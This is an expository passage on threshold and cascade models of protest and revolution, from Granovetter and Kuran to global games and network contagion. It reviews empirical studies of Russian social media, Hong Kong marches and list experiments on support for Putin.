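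The new calculation also gives the probability of a large cascade in a population where a single instigator normally fails. This probability falls exponentially as the population grows. Doubling the population roughly squares it, so a chance of one in a thousand becomes one in a million. If low thresholds are scarce and a large cascade happens anyway, most likely barely enough people were willing to join at every stage, and anyone who reconstructed it afterwards would find many moments when it nearly stopped.

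With bell-shaped thresholds, chance matters most near the bottleneck, which was at about 6% in the worked example. *Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations* (2026) finds that the decisive accidents occur within a range of turnout around the bottleneck. This range narrows with the cube root of the population, so it is ten times narrower when the population is a thousand times larger. Accidents of who happens to be present should therefore mostly average out across a whole country, but not in the single town or square where an uprising usually begins.

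### People who act out of character

So far everyone has obeyed their threshold exactly. Macy and Evtushenko dropped this assumption and gave each person a probability of taking part:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

T is the person's threshold and L is the current turnout, both in percent. The number m sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds, and was 0.2 in most of the simulations. A person whose threshold equals the current turnout has a 50% chance of taking part. With m at 0.2, the chance is 12% if the threshold is 10 points above turnout and 0.7% if it is 25 points above. People can also drop out after joining.

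Randomness in how people respond to their thresholds can make crowds more predictable. Macy and Evtushenko simulated 100 crowds of 100 people at Granovetter's critical point, with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the crowds mobilised almost completely and the others failed. With randomness added, practically all of them mobilised completely within 25 rounds.

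A gap in the thresholds stops a cascade only if nobody acts before their own threshold is reached. Sooner or later somebody does, which gives the people waiting behind the gap a reason to follow. Larger groups contain more people who might act early. Crowds of 1,000 mobilised within about 10 rounds, while crowds of 10 remained nearly as unpredictable as before.

Random behaviour can also start a cascade in a population that has too few instigators. Macy and Evtushenko call this *spontaneous instigation* and suggest it may explain surprises such as the Arab Spring. In their simulations, random behaviour allowed many cascades to succeed that would otherwise have failed, but never stopped one that would have succeeded. They conclude that unexpected failures are probably due to who was in the crowd, and unexpected successes to somebody acting out of character.

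Courtois and colleagues complain that Kuran cannot explain who protests first. One possible answer is that the first protester is an ordinary person having an unusual day.

But the assumed randomness is larger than it sounds. Someone who normally joins only when 10% of the population is on the street would march alone in about one round out of eight, and could then go home unharmed. That may be realistic for a petition or a strike in a free country. Where the police imprison anyone who protests alone, people are likely to be far more careful, so they should start protests spontaneously less often.

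### A simulated Tunisia

The Tunisian uprising of December 2010 began after a street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire in a small town. In *Modeling revolutions in networked societies*, Aguilar-Velázquez, Boyer and Boyer (2025) tried to explain how his act could have national consequences. They had no data on Tunisians' thresholds, so they instead modeled revolt as spreading from person to person, rather like an infection.

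The model has 100,000 discontented citizens with about ten contacts each, and 20,000 "oppressors" who can catch and jail them. In each time step, about one citizen rebels spontaneously. A rebel may stir up contacts, and then falls quiet again unless reactivated. The most important number is the *fear parameter*, the average number of other people whom one rebel activates. Despite its name, it goes down when people are more afraid.

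When the fear parameter is below about 1, rebels don't replace themselves and outbreaks die away. Above that, a large part of the population stays in revolt. In a simulated uprising at the critical value, between 0.1% and 1% of citizens were active for some time at first. Activity then grew roughly exponentially for about 40 time steps and levelled off at about 40% of citizens.

As fear declines, the level of revolt can jump or rise smoothly, depending on the friendships people make while protesting. In one version of the model, two rebels with a rebel friend in common could become friends, and revolt appeared abruptly once the fear parameter passed 1. In another, friendships never changed, and the level of revolt rose smoothly from zero. The jump also disappeared if new friendships ended too quickly.

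Lasting ties produced hysteresis as well. When Aguilar-Velázquez and colleagues raised the fear parameter to 2 and then slowly lowered it, the revolt continued at values well below the one at which it had started. The protesters had more contacts than before, so the old degree of fear no longer kept them apart. In the worked example, by contrast, people kept protesting because the crowd was large. Longer prison terms reduced the revolt without eliminating it, and better detection by the police helped the government only a little.

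The model makes it plausible that a small event could set off a national revolt, and that a government would afterwards need harsher repression to restore order. But it is weak evidence that this happened in Tunisia. Aguilar-Velázquez and colleagues did not fit it to the actual size of the protests. They also assumed every citizen was discontented from the start, which leaves out the government's supporters and the question of how many there were.

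### Where the threshold model breaks

Hardly anybody has measured thresholds before an uprising. Granovetter proposed inferring them afterwards from the order in which people joined. Someone who joined when 30% had already joined would get a threshold of 30%. He admitted that the method is circular unless the inferred thresholds help to predict something else.

Dozier attempted such a prediction in 1977, using the dates at which women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. He worked out how thresholds were related to the women's characteristics in 18 villages, then used the results to predict adoption in the other five. Where the characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, the threshold model did far better than standard methods, and many of its predictions were almost perfect. It did worse where they explained less than half. Granovetter warned that researchers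 could not have measured some of these characteristics beforehand. Korean villagers also had much less reason to hide what they thought than the subjects of a dictatorship do.

Thresholds can also shift during an event. Granovetter noted that this can happen when riot police arrive, and Pearlman suggests that it happened in Syria when the first protesters stirred other people's consciences. A measured distribution of thresholds might therefore be of little use a few days later.

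The model can be fitted to nearly any steady rise in turnout after the fact. Suppose 1%, 3%, 4% and 60% of a town protest on four successive Sundays. The model reproduces this exactly if 3% of people have thresholds of 1% or lower, 4% have thresholds of 3% or lower, and 60% have thresholds of 4% or lower. Since some distribution of thresholds will fit any rising series, a good fit to one uprising is no evidence that thresholds caused it.

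If thresholds are fixed, turnout in the basic equation can rise or fall, but it cannot rise and then fall, as it often does in real protests. A defender of the model can reply that people behave a little randomly or that thresholds shifted during the protest. Either may be true, but a model that allows for these explanations no longer rules out any pattern of turnout.

A sudden crowd may not be a cascade. The sociologist Max Weber pointed out that when a shower begins, people in the street all put up their umbrellas without reacting to one another. A massacre or a rise in the price of bread could similarly bring thousands of people out on the same day. To tell the difference, a researcher would need to know whether the later protesters came because of the news or because of the earlier protesters.

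## How people find out what others think

Granovetter's model assumes that everyone knows how many people are already protesting. Few people know this under a government that controls the newspapers. The police understate the size of a demonstration, editors don't report it, and people who saw it may be afraid to mention it at work. Someone who would join once 30% of the country had joined may have no idea whether the current figure is 3% or 50%.

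People can guess what others think from how they behave, but many of those others are pretending. The result is often *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most people privately reject something but wrongly believe that most others accept it. This can happen without a dictatorship. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found in *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993) that Princeton students were less comfortable with the drinking on campus than they thought the average student was. Each student knew about her own doubts but assumed that other people were as comfortable as they looked.

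Kuran's model allows for such mistakes, since people in it act on the turnout they expect. But a frightened opponent might stay home even after learning that 60% of her neighbours agree with her. She also needs to know that they will come out, and they are waiting for the same assurance about her.

### Copying for information and copying for approval

Once a few people have acted in public, others may copy them because they think the first people know something. This is an *informational cascade*. Economists worked out the logic in two 1992 papers, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

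Suppose diners are choosing between two restaurants, A and B. Each has a private tip about which is better, and each tip has a two-in-three chance of being right. The first diner's tip favours A, so he goes in. The second diner's tip also favours A, so he follows. The third has heard that B is better, but the two earlier choices outweigh her single tip, so she goes into A as well. Every later diner is in the same position. When the first two tips agree, they are both wrong one time in five, and then everybody eats in the worse restaurant. Even a queue of a hundred people reflects only the first two diners' tips, so one trustworthy review could disperse it.

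In a *reputational cascade*, people copy others to win approval or avoid punishment, whatever they believe. Suppose a factory meeting votes by show of hands on whether a colleague sabotaged a machine that everyone knows was just old. The party secretary raises his hand, then two ambitious foremen raise theirs. Each new hand makes the people who haven't raised theirs more conspicuous, so the rest join in, and the vote is unanimous even though nobody has changed their mind about the machine.

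A secret ballot would let the factory workers vote honestly, but the diners would choose the same restaurant even if nobody were watching. The difference also matters after a revolution, because an informational cascade leaves people who sincerely, if perhaps wrongly, think the old government was bad, while a reputational cascade leaves people who are pretending to think so. Kuran's model is mostly about reputation, and the political scientist Susanne Lohmann built one about information.

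### What people learn from a crowd

Lohmann developed her model in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) to explain the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig. In the model, each citizen knows only a little about how bad the government is, mostly from personal experience. Protesting is risky, so people who do it reveal something about their own experience. Everybody else watches the turnout and updates their opinion of the government. The government falls if enough people conclude that it is intolerable.

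What people learn from a protest depends on how the turnout differs from what they expected. In a hypothetical town, 500 committed opponents of the government march every week, and 10,000 moderates march only if an official has recently treated them badly. Officials have mistreated 2% of the moderates if the government is fairly decent and 6% if it is corrupt, so the townspeople should expect a crowd of 700 under a decent government and 1,100 under a corrupt one. In a second town, which differs only in having 5,000 committed opponents, they should expect 5,200 or 5,600. A crowd of 5,200 in the second town therefore suggests a decent government, even though it is much larger than the crowd of 1,100 that would suggest a corrupt one in the first.

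People watching a protest learn what others think only from the moderates who join it, because committed opponents would have marched anyway. A bystander who recognises a cautious accountant from her street learns more than she would from seeing another veteran dissident. This gives a government a reason to describe all protesters as hooligans or foreign agents, since anyone who believes the description will discount the whole crowd.

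However, the townspeople have to know roughly how many committed opponents there are. If their estimate could be wrong by a thousand, they learn very little from a difference of 400 marchers. Lohmann's model also differs from Kuran's in that private preferences change along with public ones during a cascade, because citizens learn that the government is worse than they thought. Such a cascade can still be fast, even though it involves real persuasion.

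### Why a full square matters

A thousand people who complain to their spouses about the government may each believe they are unusual. If the same thousand people protest together in a square, each can see the others and can see that the others see them. Their opposition has become *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows about it and knows that everyone else knows.

The political scientist Michael Chwe, who applied this idea to public ceremonies in *Rational Ritual* (2001), gave an example that shows why the second part of the definition matters. Four people, Anna, Ben, Clara and David, are each willing to protest if at least three of the four do, but each knows only the views of their own friends. First suppose that the friendships form a square, so that Anna and Clara are each friends with both Ben and David, but not with each other. Anna knows that she, Ben and David are willing,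 which makes three, but she doesn't know about Clara. If Clara were unwilling, Ben would know of only two willing people, himself and Anna, and would stay at home. Anna therefore can't rely on Ben or, for the same reason, on David. The others face the same problem, so nobody protests, even though all four are willing and each knows that enough people are.

Suppose instead that Anna, Ben and Clara are all friends with one another, and David is friends only with Clara. There are still four friendships, but Anna, Ben and Clara each know that the other two are willing and that the other two know it as well, so they protest.

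Chinese censors appear to have been more concerned with collective action than with criticism. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, 2013) compared social media posts that censors removed with posts they left up. The censors often left up harsh criticism of officials, but usually removed posts about events that might bring people together in the street, even if the posts supported the government.

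### Guessing how strong the government is

People also have to guess how much pressure the government can withstand. Economists study this problem with *global games*, in which each person decides whether to act after receiving a slightly inaccurate private signal. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin developed a well-known version in 1998 for speculators attacking a currency, and later researchers adapted it to revolutions.

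Let θ be the government's strength, so that if θ is 40%, the government falls when more than 40% of citizens attack it. An attacker loses c, for example through the risk of arrest, and gains 1 if the government falls. Someone who stays at home gains and loses nothing. This assumes that participants receive something that bystanders don't. Tullock doubted that many people could expect such rewards, though some of the newer models include the pride of having taken part in a victorious uprising.

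If everybody knew θ exactly, there would usually be two possible outcomes, and the model could not predict which would occur. If people expected everyone to attack, they would all attack and the government would fall, but if they expected nobody to attack, they would all stay at home.

Suppose instead that each citizen sees a signal x = θ + a small random error. A citizen whose signal is below zero thinks the government will collapse by itself, so she attacks. Someone with a slightly higher signal knows that many others have probably seen signals below zero, so he attacks too, and the same reasoning applies to people with progressively higher signals. Someone whose signal is above 100% never attacks, which discourages people with slightly lower signals. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single cut-off, and only people with signals below it attack.

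A citizen exactly at the cut-off has no idea whether most people's signals are higher or lower than hers. To her, every level of turnout from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If the government falls whenever its strength is below some critical level θ*, she gives it a probability of 1 − θ* of falling. She is undecided when this equals the cost of attacking, which gives:

θ* = 1 − c

With a cost of 0.6, governments with a strength below 40% fall and stronger ones survive. Harsher punishments that raise the cost to 0.7 also save governments between 30% and 40%.

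Turnout changes much faster than strength. Suppose the cost is 0.6 and the errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. About 1% of citizens attack a government with a strength of 50%, 40% attack at 40%, and 96% attack at 30%. If the signals are five times as accurate, turnout rises from about 1% to 96% as strength falls from 42% to 38%. A government could weaken by a percentage point a year for decades and face almost no protest until the last few years.

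This precise prediction depends on people getting most of their information privately. If everybody watches the same accurate broadcast and knows that everybody else is watching, the two self-fulfilling outcomes can return. That agrees with Chwe's argument that public events let people coordinate, though they may coordinate on staying at home.

### What propaganda does

The economist Chris Edmond added propaganda to this kind of model in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2013). The government can secretly spend resources to make itself look stronger, which raises everyone's signal by the same amount. Citizens know that governments do this and try to allow for it.

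Citizens can't fully allow for propaganda because they don't know how much the government is exaggerating its strength. Governments that are sure to fall don't waste money on propaganda, and very strong ones need little. Those just strong enough to be saved by it exaggerate the most. A citizen who sees a signal that the government's strength is 60% can't tell whether it is really 60%, or 45% with a lot of propaganda.

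More information can then help the government. When signals are very accurate, they lie close together, so a small exaggeration can push nearly everybody past the cut-off. Edmond distinguishes the quantity of information from its reliability, meaning how hard it is for the government to distort. Radio and mass newspapers in the totalitarian states of the early twentieth century gave citizens more information and governments more control over it, and both changes helped the rulers. Social media may increase both quantity and reliability. In Edmond's model, a percentage increase in reliability has twice the effect of an equal percentage increase in quantity, so the government becomes weaker if both rise by about the same percentage.

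Propaganda can also work when nobody believes it. The political scientist Haifeng Huang argued in *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) that a government shows its power by making everyone sit through tedious political lessons. Huang surveyed Chinese students and found that those who knew more of the official material were not more satisfied with the government, but they thought it better able to keep order and were less willing to take part in dissent.

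### Who can see whom

Most people learn about a protest from those around them. In *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* (2002), the sociologist Duncan Watts assumed that each person joins once a certain share of their own contacts have joined. If that threshold is 18%, someone with five contacts will join as soon as one of them does, since that is 20%, but someone with six contacts needs two, because one is only about 17%.

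A cascade can cross the whole network only if enough of the people who would join after a single contact does are connected to one another. This fails if people have very few contacts, because the network is split into separate groups, or very many, because one protesting friend among fifty has little influence. When the number of contacts is just below the upper limit for cascades, almost every small disturbance dies out, but occasionally one that looks no different at the start spreads to nearly everybody.

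News spreads quickly through *long ties*, which connect people who have no friends in common, such as you and a cousin in another city. Damon Centola and Michael Macy (2007) argued in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* that risky behaviour spreads differently. You can learn about a demonstration from your cousin alone, but you may need to hear from several people you know before you go. They call this kind of spread a *complex contagion*.

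In a simple model, people stand in a ring. Each is friends with the two nearest people on each side and will join a protest once two friends have. If two neighbours start protesting, the person next to them has two protesting friends and joins, then the next person does, and so on around the ring. If friendships between people far apart on the ring replace most of these, more people soon have one protesting friend, but few have two, and the protest may stop.

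In 2010, Centola tested how network structure affects the spread of behaviour by placing 1,528 volunteers in online health networks and giving each the same number of contacts. In clustered networks, 54% of people registered for a health forum, compared with 38% in networks with random ties. Registering for a forum is much safer than protesting, but if danger makes people want more reassurance, clusters such as workplaces, congregations and groups of football supporters should matter even more for protest.

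In *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2020), Ian Lustick and Dan Miodownik simulated people who knew only about part of the society around them. They found that the size of this "zone of knowledge" affected how likely a cascade was.

Protest can spread more easily when people see only those near them. Suppose a town has 10,000 houses on a grid, with one person in each. Everyone can see only the eight nearest houses, and joins a protest when 25% of the people they can see have joined. If two next-door neighbours protest, their shared neighbours see two protesters out of eight people and join, and eventually the whole town does. If everyone could see the entire town, they would see two protesters out of 10,000 people, and no one else would join.

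Limited knowledge can also stop a cascade. Suppose that a street runs right across the town and its residents will join a protest only if at least 50% of the people they can see are protesting. They would see at most three of their eight neighbours protesting, so the protest would never cross the street. If they could see the whole town, they would join once more than half of it was protesting. So a government that keeps people ignorant of events elsewhere may prevent a national uprising while making local ones easier to start.

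### VK and the Russian protests of 2011

Protests broke out across Russia in December 2011 after fraud in the parliamentary elections. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) tried to measure how much VK, the country's most popular social network, had contributed. Directly comparing cities would be misleading, because a city full of young graduates might have both more VK users and more protesters even if VK had no effect on protests.

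The Russian social network VK spread across cities partly by accident. Pavel Durov launched it in October 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and most of the first users were students there. Their friends and relatives at home joined early too. Cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's five-year cohort therefore had more VK users in 2011, while the number of students they sent in older and younger cohorts had no such effect. Enikolopov and colleagues used this variation to compare 625 cities and estimated that 10% more VK users raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%.

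Cities with more VK users gave the government more support, both at the polls and in a survey taken weeks before the election, so VK does not seem to have increased protest by turning people against the government. Its effect on protest was larger in bigger cities, and appeared only once the network had enough users. There were also fewer protests where users were split between VK and Facebook, though this was clear only in larger cities. News of the fraud was available on both networks, so the split should have mattered only if people needed to be on the same one to organise.

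Three years later, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) reported in *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* that the coordinates of 58 cities were wrong, which had distorted two control variables, the distances to Moscow and to Saint Petersburg. With the right coordinates, Durov's cohort no longer predicted VK use. The F-statistic, a standard measure of the strength of that link, fell from 10.97 to about 0.7; researchers usually want at least 10.

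The team blamed the lost link on the almost perfect correlation (0.98) between the two corrected distances across cities. Replacing them with driving distances restored the link and gave similar results, about 4.3 percentage points and 18% for 10% more users. But when two controls are so closely correlated, the estimates for both are usually imprecise, and here both corrected distances still predicted VK use strongly. The estimate for Durov's cohort also shrank to about a fifth of its former size without becoming less precise, so the original link may have partly reflected geography. Even in the preferred version, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on the probability of a protest runs from about 1.6 to 11.6 points. The study is reasonable evidence that VK helped people to protest, but it doesn't settle by how much.

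It also can't isolate the effect of learning what others will do. A VK user might have gone because she learned where to meet, because a friend asked her, or because she saw that thousands of others were going. An experiment in Hong Kong tested the last of these directly.

### When a bigger crowd keeps people at home

Hong Kong's democrats marched every year on 1 July, the anniversary of the territory's return to China. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied the 2016 march with 1,234 students at one university. A week before the march, the researchers asked the students whether they planned to go and how many of the others they thought would. About 17% planned to go. The day before the march, the researchers told this figure to a randomly chosen two-thirds of the students, and two weeks after it they asked all the students whether they had gone.

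Students who had guessed too low now expected turnout to be 4.5 percentage points higher on average, and those who had guessed too high expected it to be 9.5 points lower. The first group became less likely to march and the second more likely, the opposite of what should happen if people have thresholds.

| Original guess | Told that 17% planned to march | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 8 of 585 marched (1.4%) | 10 of 288 marched (3.5%) |
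| Above 17% | 18 of 248 marched (7.3%) | 1 of 113 marched (0.9%) |

The head counts here are calculated from the percentages that Cantoni and colleagues report. Only 37 students marched. The difference in the first row is significant only at the 10% level, and the larger difference in the second row depends on a comparison group of 113 students, of whom one marched. If three more of them had marched, the gap would have shrunk from 6.4 points to 3.7. However, the two groups independently show a difference in the same direction, and the most likely biases would have produced the opposite result. Students who wanted to please the researchers, or who took a march's popularity as a sign of a good cause, would have been more eager to go after hearing a higher number.

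Expecting a larger march could make a student less likely to join for several reasons. A student who thinks enough people are already going may leave it to them. The students also believed that a larger march was more likely to provoke a violent crackdown, as well as more likely to succeed. And joining a small protest is a better way for students to show their friends their commitment. Cantoni and colleagues found some support for each explanation but could not establish which mattered most.

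Economists call protest decisions *strategic complements* if each person is more likely to go when others do, and *strategic substitutes* if each is less likely to go. Granovetter's and Kuran's models and the global game all assume complements. In a 2016 review of the field, Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik wrote that complementarity "characterizes mass protests". The Hong Kong result contradicts that claim as a general rule.

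A cascade requires complementarity, meaning that people are more willing to join when they expect others to. Suppose instead that 20% of people would march if they expected nobody else to, and that each extra percentage point of expected turnout deters 0.55% of the population, roughly the effect the team estimated in Hong Kong. Turnout then settles at about 13%. If a rumour raises expectations, fewer people come, and if the police scare some away, others take their place. These responses make the protest hard to eliminate, but they also prevent a cascade.

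Cantoni and colleagues don't think that expecting a larger turnout discourages people from joining every kind of protest. Hong Kong's march was legal, annual and part of a long campaign, so a student who missed one could go to the next, and the authorities tolerated small crowds more readily than large ones. Where every protest is illegal, a crackdown is close to certain whatever the size of the crowd, and a bigger crowd mainly reduces each person's chance of arrest. They therefore expect a larger anticipated turnout to encourage people to join uprisings that will either topple a ruler or fail for good. The discouraging effect found in 2016 did not prevent much larger protests in Hong Kong later. In June 2019 organisers claimed turnouts of one million and then two million, compared with 26,000 at the march in the experiment.

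Later experiments have had mixed results. Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021), in *Free-Riding for Future*, surveyed 1,510 adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne before and after the climate strike of September 2019, and gave a randomly chosen group of them information about others' plans. About 11% of the adults took part, so the study included far more protesters than the one in Hong Kong. Expecting turnout to be one percentage point higher reduced a person's probability of going by 0.67 percentage points. However, a climate march in Germany is even safer than a march in Hong Kong was.

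In *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues showed 1,464 supporters of two opposed movements, one left-wing and one right-wing, either high or low official estimates of turnout. When their own side's protest looked larger, right-leaning supporters became less willing to join and left-leaning supporters became more willing. Hager and colleagues suggest that social motives are stronger on the left. The experiment measured intentions, which are a poor guide to behaviour. In Hong Kong, for example, 17% of students planned to march and 3% did.

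None of these experiments took place under a government that bans all protest, which is where preference cascades matter most. They also changed people's beliefs about strangers rather than friends. In Chile, Felipe González found that students were more likely to skip school and protest when their classmates did. In a later Hong Kong study by Cantoni's team, paying students to attend one march made them more likely to attend another a year later, but only if the researchers had also paid enough of their friends. Students may be happy to let strangers march without them but still go if their friends are going.

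## What surveys and experiments show

Pollsters can't find out how many people secretly oppose a ruler just by asking, because someone who hides her opinion from colleagues will probably hide it from an interviewer too. A *list experiment* estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without any one of them revealing it. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues describe one they ran in January 2015, ten months after Russia annexed Crimea. At the time, 86% of Russians told interviewers they supported President Vladimir Putin.

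The team randomly split about 1,600 people into two groups. Interviewers showed one group the names of three politicians, Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov, and asked how many they supported, but not which ones. The other group saw the same list with Putin added. If someone in the second group answers "two", the interviewer can't tell whether Putin is one of the two.

People who saw three names supported 1.11 of them on average, and people who saw four supported 1.92. The lists were assigned at random, so the difference of 0.81 should be due to the fourth name, Putin, meaning that about 81% of people supported him. This was five points below the share who said so when asked directly, and the gap was not statistically significant. Frye and colleagues concluded that most of Putin's support was sincere.

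### The trouble with lists

A list doesn't hide everyone's view of Putin. An opponent who also dislikes the other three politicians has to answer "zero", which reveals her opposition. If she says "one" to be safe, the list overstates Putin's support. This was a real worry because Russians like few politicians, but the team found little evidence that it changed the results much.

List experiments are also imprecise, because people's opinions of the other three politicians add noise. The 95% confidence interval for Putin's support was 70% to 91% with the list, compared with 85% to 88% for the direct question.

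The most serious problem is *artificial deflation*, in which people count fewer items than they would endorse one at a time, especially on longer lists. This makes anyone added to a list look less popular, even if people aren't afraid to criticise him. To check for it, Frye and colleagues ran placebo tests with people whom Russians had no obvious reason to lie about, including Fidel Castro, the former leader of Cuba. In 2015, 60% of respondents supported Castro when asked directly, but the list estimate was nine points lower, so deflation could explain the whole gap for Putin.

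The gaps were much larger when the team repeated the surveys between 2020 and 2022. The table below includes Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union until 1982, and Pavel Grudinin, who was a Communist presidential candidate.

| Survey | Politician | Support when asked directly | Support estimated from lists | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40% and 44% | 23 and 19 |
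| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69% | 46% and 48% | 23 and 21 |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| June 2021 | Grudinin | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% | 14 |

Taken at face value, the lists imply that 10% to 20% of Russians were hiding their disapproval of Putin and that about as many were pretending to admire Castro and Brezhnev, though it is hard to see why they would pretend that. Replacing the other politicians on the list with harmless statements, such as "I am satisfied with my income level", widened the gaps to 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro.

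Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader whom the government jailed in January 2021, was an exception. About a fifth of Russians said openly that they supported him, and the lists gave roughly the same figure. If lists make everyone look less popular, more people probably supported Navalny than said so. Frye and colleagues think Putin was most likely about as popular as the polls suggested, but they don't claim to have proved it.

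Subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's in March 2021 leaves about zero, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so one Russian in ten could have been hiding disapproval without the surveys detecting it. The surveys are far too imprecise to predict a cascade. In the bell-shaped example based on Granovetter's model, a protest stalled when instigators made up 1.9% of the population and took over the country when they made up 2.7%.

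### Who left the ruling party first

Surveys are better at showing which people change sides. Support for United Russia, Russia's ruling party, collapsed around the parliamentary election of December 2011, when its official share of the vote fell from 64% to 49%. *Who Defects?* (Hale and Colton, 2017) draws on interviews with the same sample of Russians in 2008, when the party was at its strongest, and shortly after the collapse. Hale and Colton could therefore identify defectors without relying on people's memories of their earlier views.

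The people who defected early and eagerly tended to come from less socially vulnerable groups and were more likely to believe that the regime had little popular support. Both findings fit Kuran's model, in which people come forward sooner if they have less to lose or expect more people to join them. Early defectors also tended to live in more mixed communities and to rely more on other people to interpret events. Hale and Colton conclude that the cascade was partly reputational and partly informational.

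Neither enthusiasm for democracy nor the mass media, including social media, played much part. Enikolopov and colleagues did find that the social network VK increased protest in 2011, but they also found that it didn't turn people against the government. VK may therefore have helped existing opponents to meet without creating new ones.

Defectors are more likely to think the regime is unpopular, but this link is harder to interpret. People may abandon a party because they think others have, or they may be disappointed themselves and assume that others are too.

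### Rallying to Putin after Crimea

People can also falsify their preferences in a ruler's favour. Putin's approval rose from about 60% to 80% after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In *Increased but Insincere Support?*, Costik (2022) describes this rise, quoting the political scientist Henry Hale, as a "regime defection cascade in reverse". In *Authoritarian Rallying as Reputational Cascade?*, Hale (2021) argues that three quarters of the people who rallied to Putin were dissembling in some way.

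The evidence comes from two surveys of about 1,650 people each, in 2012 and 2015, although only 1,027 people took part in both. Hale's *Supplementary Materials* (2021) define a rallier as someone who didn't claim in 2012 to have voted for Putin that year, but said in 2015 that they would now vote for him. A rallier counts as dissembling if they also claimed in 2015 to have voted for him in 2012.

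The sample sizes in the supplement imply that 445 people in the main analysis hadn't claimed a vote for Putin in 2012. By 2015, 169 of them still didn't support him and 276 had rallied to him. Of those 276, 210 (76%) now said they had voted for Putin all along.

Some of the 210 may not have been lying in 2015. People often wrongly remember voting for the winner. Others may have voted for Putin in 2012 but been embarrassed to admit it that year, when protesters were filling the streets of Moscow. And someone can lie about an old vote but sincerely support Putin now.

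Hale tested the last possibility with another experiment in the 2015 survey. Interviewers asked people how much they trusted Putin on a scale from 0 to 10, and for a random half they added the words "now that Crimea has rejoined the Russian Federation". If the annexation had won the dissemblers over, the reminder should have raised their trust. It raised trust among 277 sincere supporters, whose trust was already above 9. Among 97 dissemblers, average trust fell slightly, but the change was not significant. Hale takes this as a sign that they were pretending about their current support too, but calls the result far from definitive because so few people took part.

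The list experiments from early 2015 suggest that not all of Hale's 210 dissemblers privately disapproved of Putin. The dissemblers were about a fifth of everyone interviewed in both years. If all of them had disapproved, the estimates of Putin's support should have been in the mid-60s, and lower still with artificial deflation. The estimates were 79% to 81%, and none of the confidence intervals went below 69%. Many of the dissemblers probably quite liked Putin and exaggerated how long they had done so. Ralliers who had thought well of Putin's leadership in 2012 were also more likely to dissemble, as Kuran's model would predict, since people pretend more easily when the pretence is close to what they believe.

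The share of Russians who thought that a majority supported Putin rose from 47% in 2012 to 84% in 2015. People who thought so in 2015 were about 31 percentage points more likely to have rallied to him than those who didn't. What they had thought in 2012 made no difference, so again the belief could be a result of rallying as well as a cause. Hale found that television and social media both helped to spread the impression that supporting Putin was the acceptable thing to do.

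### When low ratings lower support

To test whether beliefs about a ruler's popularity affect support for him, researchers have to change those beliefs. Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues did this in four Russian surveys between November 2020 and September 2021 (*Endogenous Popularity*, 2023). Putin's ratings were then high compared with other politicians' but low by his own standards, so the researchers could truthfully describe them as either high or low.

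Some respondents, chosen at random, read that about two-thirds of Russians supported the president and that this was a strong and stable majority. Others read that only about two-thirds supported him, fewer than in recent years. A third group read nothing about the ratings. Everyone then said whether they supported him.

| Survey | People | Support with no information | Effect of "high ratings" | Effect of "low ratings" |
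|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020, national, face to face | 1,554 | 63% | −2 points | −8 points |
| June 2021, national, online | 1,503 | 52% | +1 point | −6 points |
| August 2021, regional, online | 16,329 | 56% | 0 points | −11 points |
| September 2021, national, face to face | 1,277 | 67% | −2 points | −7 points |

Describing Putin's ratings as low reduced support every time, and describing them as high never had a significant effect. Buckley and colleagues suggest that most people may already have thought Putin was popular, so they learned nothing new from hearing that his ratings were high. They cite a December 2021 poll, but only about 42% of Russians in that poll believed that most citizens supported the president, so the description should have surprised many people. They also suggest that people may simply pay more attention to bad news. The "low ratings" version also described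 Putin as in decline, which may have mattered more than the low ratings themselves.

Kuran's theory implies that the people who dropped their support had disliked Putin all along and now felt safer admitting it. Buckley and colleagues tested this by adding a list experiment to the August survey. Because the list conceals each person's opinion, someone who is only hiding hers has no reason to change her answer, whatever she reads about his ratings. But support estimated from the list fell by 12 points, close to the 11-point drop in the direct question. Artificial deflation is less of a problem here because it should affect people equally whichever description they read, and cancel out.

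The evidence therefore favours a sincere change of mind. However, the list estimate is uncertain by about 8 points either way, and some of the change may have come from people who stopped hiding what they already thought. The interviewers also asked for opinions moments after describing the ratings, so it is not known whether the effect would have lasted.

### Why sincere change complicates Kuran's account

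In Kuran's 1989 model, private preferences stay fixed during a cascade. If the number of open opponents also affects what people privately want, each new opponent makes opposition safer for the next person and gives that person a reason to think less of the government.

In the worked example of Kuran's model, a mild government supporter at x = 0.4 would join the opposition once 80% of people had. Suppose he learns how unpopular the government is, and this moves him to x = 0.5. His threshold falls to about 67%, and if he joins, he pretends less than he would have before. If a whole population shifts this way, it can cross a tipping point that seemed far off when the protests began.

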